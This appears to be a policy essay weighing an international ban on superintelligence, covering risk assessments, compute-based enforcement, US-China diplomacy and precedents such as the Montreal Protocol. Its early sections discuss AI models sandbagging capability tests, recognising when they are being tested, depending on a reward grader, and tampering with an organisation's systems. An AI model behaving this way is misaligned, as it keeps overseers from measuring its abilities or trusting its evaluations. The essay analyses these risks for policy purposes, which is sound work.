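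After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its rating for the danger of AI tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its argument about misalignment with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists several ways the argument could fail, including the two that most worry people who expect no warning. Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

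METR staff reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

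If models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, they will become less safe as they improve, unless safeguards improve too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Supporters of a ban can argue for acting now, while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe, but sceptics can reply that this weakness means no ban is needed yet and that governments should watch capabilities closely.

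Warning signs could reveal a system's aims or its capabilities. A misaligned system that hid its aims would not give the first kind of warning, but people might still get the second. A conditional ban triggered by a capability threshold could therefore still work even if tests can't detect bad aims. It would fail if a system deliberately did badly on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The case for waiting for a warning before imposing a ban is stronger if legislators base it on capability tests, and if somebody can show that models aren't sandbagging.

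The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio (2026) chaired with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, reached a compatible conclusion in February, before the summer's incidents. It defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to tell tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

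Bengio's report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may lock in ineffective rules, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people unprotected. The report endorses no policy. Its findings on testing AI systems support people who distrust the tests, and its findings on current systems support people who think there is time to prepare.

### Measurements that could separate the two views

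The joint statement reported ongoing work on measurements to show which future is coming. The experiments and incidents suggest some useful ones. For example, researchers could repeat the reward-seeking test on each new generation of models after full safety training. If the models' dependence on the grader kept growing, good results on safety tests would become steadily less reassuring. If safety training removed that dependence, sceptics could fairly argue that developers were bringing the problem under control.

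Before releasing a model, developers could also publish predictions of how it will misbehave, then compare them with what happens in use. If they predicted most of the later incidents, that would show that tests carry over to real conditions, at least for equally capable systems. The record so far is poor, since Anthropic took months to find some incidents that had already happened.

Neither measurement could rule out a system that behaves well until it has a chance to do harm. Researchers could not distinguish it from a safe system unless they could examine its internal workings well enough to identify its aims. The joint statement lists this kind of research among the work both sides want to fund.

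Letting AI automate AI research completely would provide the most revealing evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor have said in advance that a surge in progress would weaken their view. If progress instead stalled for lack of real-world data, the mechanism behind the scenario in *AI 2027* would have failed. But Amodei wants to forbid full automation and Narayanan wants governments to regulate it, so people on both sides have good reason to prevent the experiment.

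## Whether a ban would lower the risk

Even a grave risk justifies a ban only if the ban reduces it. Some people would try to build superintelligence illegally, so governments need a way to catch them, and enough governments have to be willing to do it. MIRI's draft treaty sets out one of the most detailed plans for enforcing a ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition that polices AI mainly through its hardware, since training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

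### Finding the chips

The coalition would start by locating existing AI chips. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, want police and intelligence agencies to combine supply-chain records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. They reject a voluntary register because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

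Large data centres would be fairly easy to find because they use so much electricity. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts, as much as more than 50,000 American homes. A thousand draw less than one megawatt, which could plausibly be a factory's ordinary use. At full speed, a thousand H100s would reach the treaty's training limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 days, but would need more than 30 years to reach 10^27. A search would therefore be much more likely to catch a developer who needs as much computing power as today's leading companies than one who has learned to manage with far less.

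Inspectors would also start with incomplete records of where AI chips are. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

New chips are easier to count, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and only a few factories use those machines. This advantage will shrink as China builds its own industry, because other countries will need China's cooperation to count the advanced chips it makes. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was developing its own, though it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

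### Telling training from ordinary use

The treaty would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to tell whether a chip was running an old model or training a new one. At first, they would have constant physical access to the monitored sites that house clusters of more than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips can later replace some of these inspections. These mechanisms are at an early stage, and an owner whose chips nobody had located could refuse to install the software they require.

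Modern training methods make it harder to tell whether a model is being trained or just used. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation can go into the model's attempts at a task, which look like ordinary use. Inspectors might therefore need to check whether anyone was changing the weights, and few companies or armies would welcome that. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information.

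Someone could also cheat by keeping every site small. One cluster of the permitted size would need years to exceed the ban's limit on training operations, but 60 of them working together at 40% of full speed would take about a month. Distant clusters lose time exchanging results, though engineers have reduced the loss. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights on machines spread across three continents. The training took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, which is above the treaty's monitoring threshold but well below the banned level. A law could treat linked clusters as one, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were linked.

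Secret state projects are the hardest to catch, because the government that should be helping with the search is hiding the site. It can build underground, generate its own electricity and threaten anyone who talks. Scher and colleagues count such projects among the main threats to the agreement, along with countries that never join. They think large secret facilities probably don't exist yet but may appear as governments see the strategic value of superintelligence. Foreign spies and satellites would help find them. Western intelligence agencies found Iran's buried uranium plant at Fordow before it began enriching, but an illegal data centre can look exactly like a legal one.

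### How a compute limit ages

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over six years, 10^24 operations would achieve as much as 10^27 do now. The largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites would have to shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years to give the same assurance. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong.

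Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold, which equals roughly two years of normal progress. A jump of that size could make a limit unsafe before anyone had time to lower it.

The price of running a model of a given ability has also fallen steeply. That partly reflects cheaper hardware, so it doesn't show how quickly a training limit would become outdated. But how long a limit stays effective depends heavily on how fast training efficiency improves. If training became ten times more efficient each year rather than three, 10^24 operations would match today's 10^27 in three years instead of about six.

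A treaty could lower its computing limit every year to keep up with better algorithms, but each cut would bring more harmless computing under inspection. The alternative is to stop the algorithms from improving.

### Limits on research

This is why the treaty would forbid research that advances general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for governments to interview. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would provide more information. Developers could use only approved methods in the mid-sized training runs that the treaty allows, so an unfamiliar algorithm in one of those runs would be evidence of illegal research.

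A better algorithm may fit on a few pages, though, and a researcher can test an early version on a handful of chips. The count of skilled people also leaves out AI systems that do research. Anthropic has already met its own threshold for AI-driven progress, and the treaty would leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Their 2025 draft focuses on training and would now probably need those more invasive controls. The research rules are therefore the weakest part of the plan, and they get weaker the longer governments wait.

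If the coalition caught a violator, it would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that members might have to use military force, and cites the US strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But bombing a data centre wouldn't destroy a finished model that had been copied elsewhere. No one could safely bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, so the United States and China would have to comply willingly, though force might restrain weaker states.

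### How much time a pause buys

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Neither figure is the time until superintelligence, which nobody knows.

A six-month pause would lower the risk only slightly if safety research moved at a modest pace. In one of Bostrom's examples, research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. At that rate, an initial risk of 5% would fall to about 4.7% in six months. A national pause could be more useful as a first move in negotiations. Lifland would pause partly to show China that the United States was serious. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, thinks the US government could already, with little preparation,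 make American companies slow down.

A pause by a single company delays dangerous capabilities less. Lifland calculates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model will postpone them by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the calculation slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working on better methods during those six weeks.

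Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model in its own capabilities research. Lifland estimates that continuing this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimate and the paper's both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent.

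Amodei hopes that pacing could gain a year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposals would not. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay and proposes holding off superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making laboratories more transparent.

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, which they said the world lacks. If they are right, inspectors could not start work immediately.

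### The American and Chinese positions

Neither the United States nor China supports a ban on superintelligence. In September 2026, Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). A few days later, he said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and shouldn't cooperate with China while the United States leads by so much (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). A treaty would require the United States to give up that lead, as Scher and colleagues admit.

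Xi Jinping sounds more receptive. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and said AI should always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account (Xiong 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). But he did not propose a halt. In July China launched an organisation of 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, to share AI more widely. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council against safety measures that deny countries technology. A cap on training would deny them technology, though it would apply to rich countries too.

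The United States and China have agreed on smaller steps. In September they set up talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", is misleading, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version, which calls them an AI dialogue. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November that no major military operation should start without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

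Scher and colleagues would also begin with steps that build confidence and transparency, so the incident channel could be a start. However, it doesn't limit anyone's training, and the United States further restricted China's access to AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Supporters of a ban reply that governments would sign once they understood the danger, since no leader wants to die. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* concedes that a state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The median answer in the best-known survey of AI researchers was also 5%. Leaders who thought extinction nearly certain would keep to a treaty out of self-interest, but at 5% some would be tempted to cheat, and the treaty would depend much more on inspections.

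### Earlier bans

Several earlier bans offer partial precedents. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) cites human cloning and biological and chemical weapons as examples of red lines, but warns that a ban alone seldom stops a technology from spreading. The table compares four cases, including a ban that scientists have only proposed.

| Ban | Danger proved beforehand? | Substitute? | Cheating visible? | Main likeness to AI |
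|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes | Yes, other weapons | Rarely | States can disguise the work as civilian |
| Human reproductive cloning, from the 1990s | Partly, in animals | Mostly, fertility treatment | Only after a birth | Nobody had made the banned thing |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1987 | Largely | Yes, for most uses | Yes, in the air | Global harm from a profitable industry |
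| Mirror life, proposed in 2024 | No | Partly | Hardly | Irreversible danger predicted from theory |

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly using civilian research institutes as cover. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, whereas MIRI's treaty would have many. AI should also be easier to police than biological weapons for as long as dangerous training needs large numbers of chips, because germs can be grown in ordinary laboratory equipment. However, a hidden violation could do far more harm than the Soviet programme did, because a single superintelligence might cause human extinction.

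Bans on human cloning have held so far, in that nobody has shown that a cloned human exists, but that may be mostly because few people want one. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies after doing the work in secret, so rules against altering human reproduction need active enforcement. Superintelligence would attract far more money and military interest than cloning has.

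The Montreal Protocol, the agreement to protect the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for acting on incomplete evidence. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the protocol in 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. Companies could switch to other chemicals, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. When emissions of one banned chemical rose again in the 2010s, scientists detected the increase in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. An illegal training run can't be detected in the atmosphere, and specialised AI could replace only some of what people hope to get from superintelligence.

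The case against creating mirror life is the one that most resembles the case against superintelligence. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and spread uncontrollably, and recommended that nobody create them without compelling evidence of safety. Nobody had made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves, so their warning shows that researchers can turn against a technology because of an argument, without waiting for an accident. However, a ban on superintelligence would require AI companies to give up the centre of their business, which is harder than giving up a distant research goal.

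### Less careful developers

Chesterman warns that a ban may drive work underground or offshore, where developers might take fewer precautions. Suppose superintelligence carries a 5% risk of extinction if careful companies build it legally and a 20% risk if somebody builds it illegally. A ban would then lower the risk only if the chance of anyone building it illegally were below 25%.

A ban in the United States alone could easily fail to lower the risk, because Chinese companies could carry on openly. This objection is weaker against a treaty that includes both countries. Anyone still developing advanced AI would have fewer chips, be unable to recruit openly, and have much less published research to copy.

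The argument that a ban would move the work elsewhere also assumes that careful companies are much safer than others. METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's July models mainly to their limited abilities. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, one built by a careful developer might be almost as dangerous as one built by a reckless developer. In that case, moving the work elsewhere would add little risk, and any delay would be a gain.

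### Surveillance and authoritarian control

A government that tracks chips and monitors researchers could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues answer that governments already inspect nuclear sites, control exports and restrict the publication of nuclear research. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, sharing control among several countries and making the monitoring transparent. They also think an uncontrolled AI race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than a ban would.

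The reply is convincing for data centres, since a government can watch a few thousand large buildings without watching citizens. It is less convincing for researchers, because inspectors might want to interview them and read their private messages. It would fail for home computers, which enforcement would increasingly have to cover as training costs fall. A government that wanted to avoid mass surveillance would therefore have to keep the research limits effective or accept that the ban would eventually stop working.

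### A sudden restart

MIRI's treaty would let countries keep using existing chips and making new ones, and would track the new ones. A country that left the agreement could start training on its chips at once and might finish a very large run within months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but as a compromise they chose not to dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. Dismantling might force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but it would also take away AI that people already use safely. The treaty relies instead on other countries to notice and respond quickly.

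An orderly end to a ban could be dangerous too. Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that if a ban on deploying AI lacked strong public support, research would probably continue. Investors could fund more powerful systems while they waited for the law to change, then release them all at once. People would have had no chance to learn from weaker versions, and many workers could lose their jobs at the same time.

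This is a good argument against banning only the sale of advanced AI. A ban that also stopped large training runs and research into better algorithms would leave developers with old models when it ended, even if they had plenty of chips. Governments could then raise the training limit in stages and test each generation before allowing the next. That would be safer than an unrestricted restart only if alignment researchers had made progress during the ban, so it would have to let them keep working. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that a ban driven by anger over lost jobs might also stigmatise or forbid alignment research.
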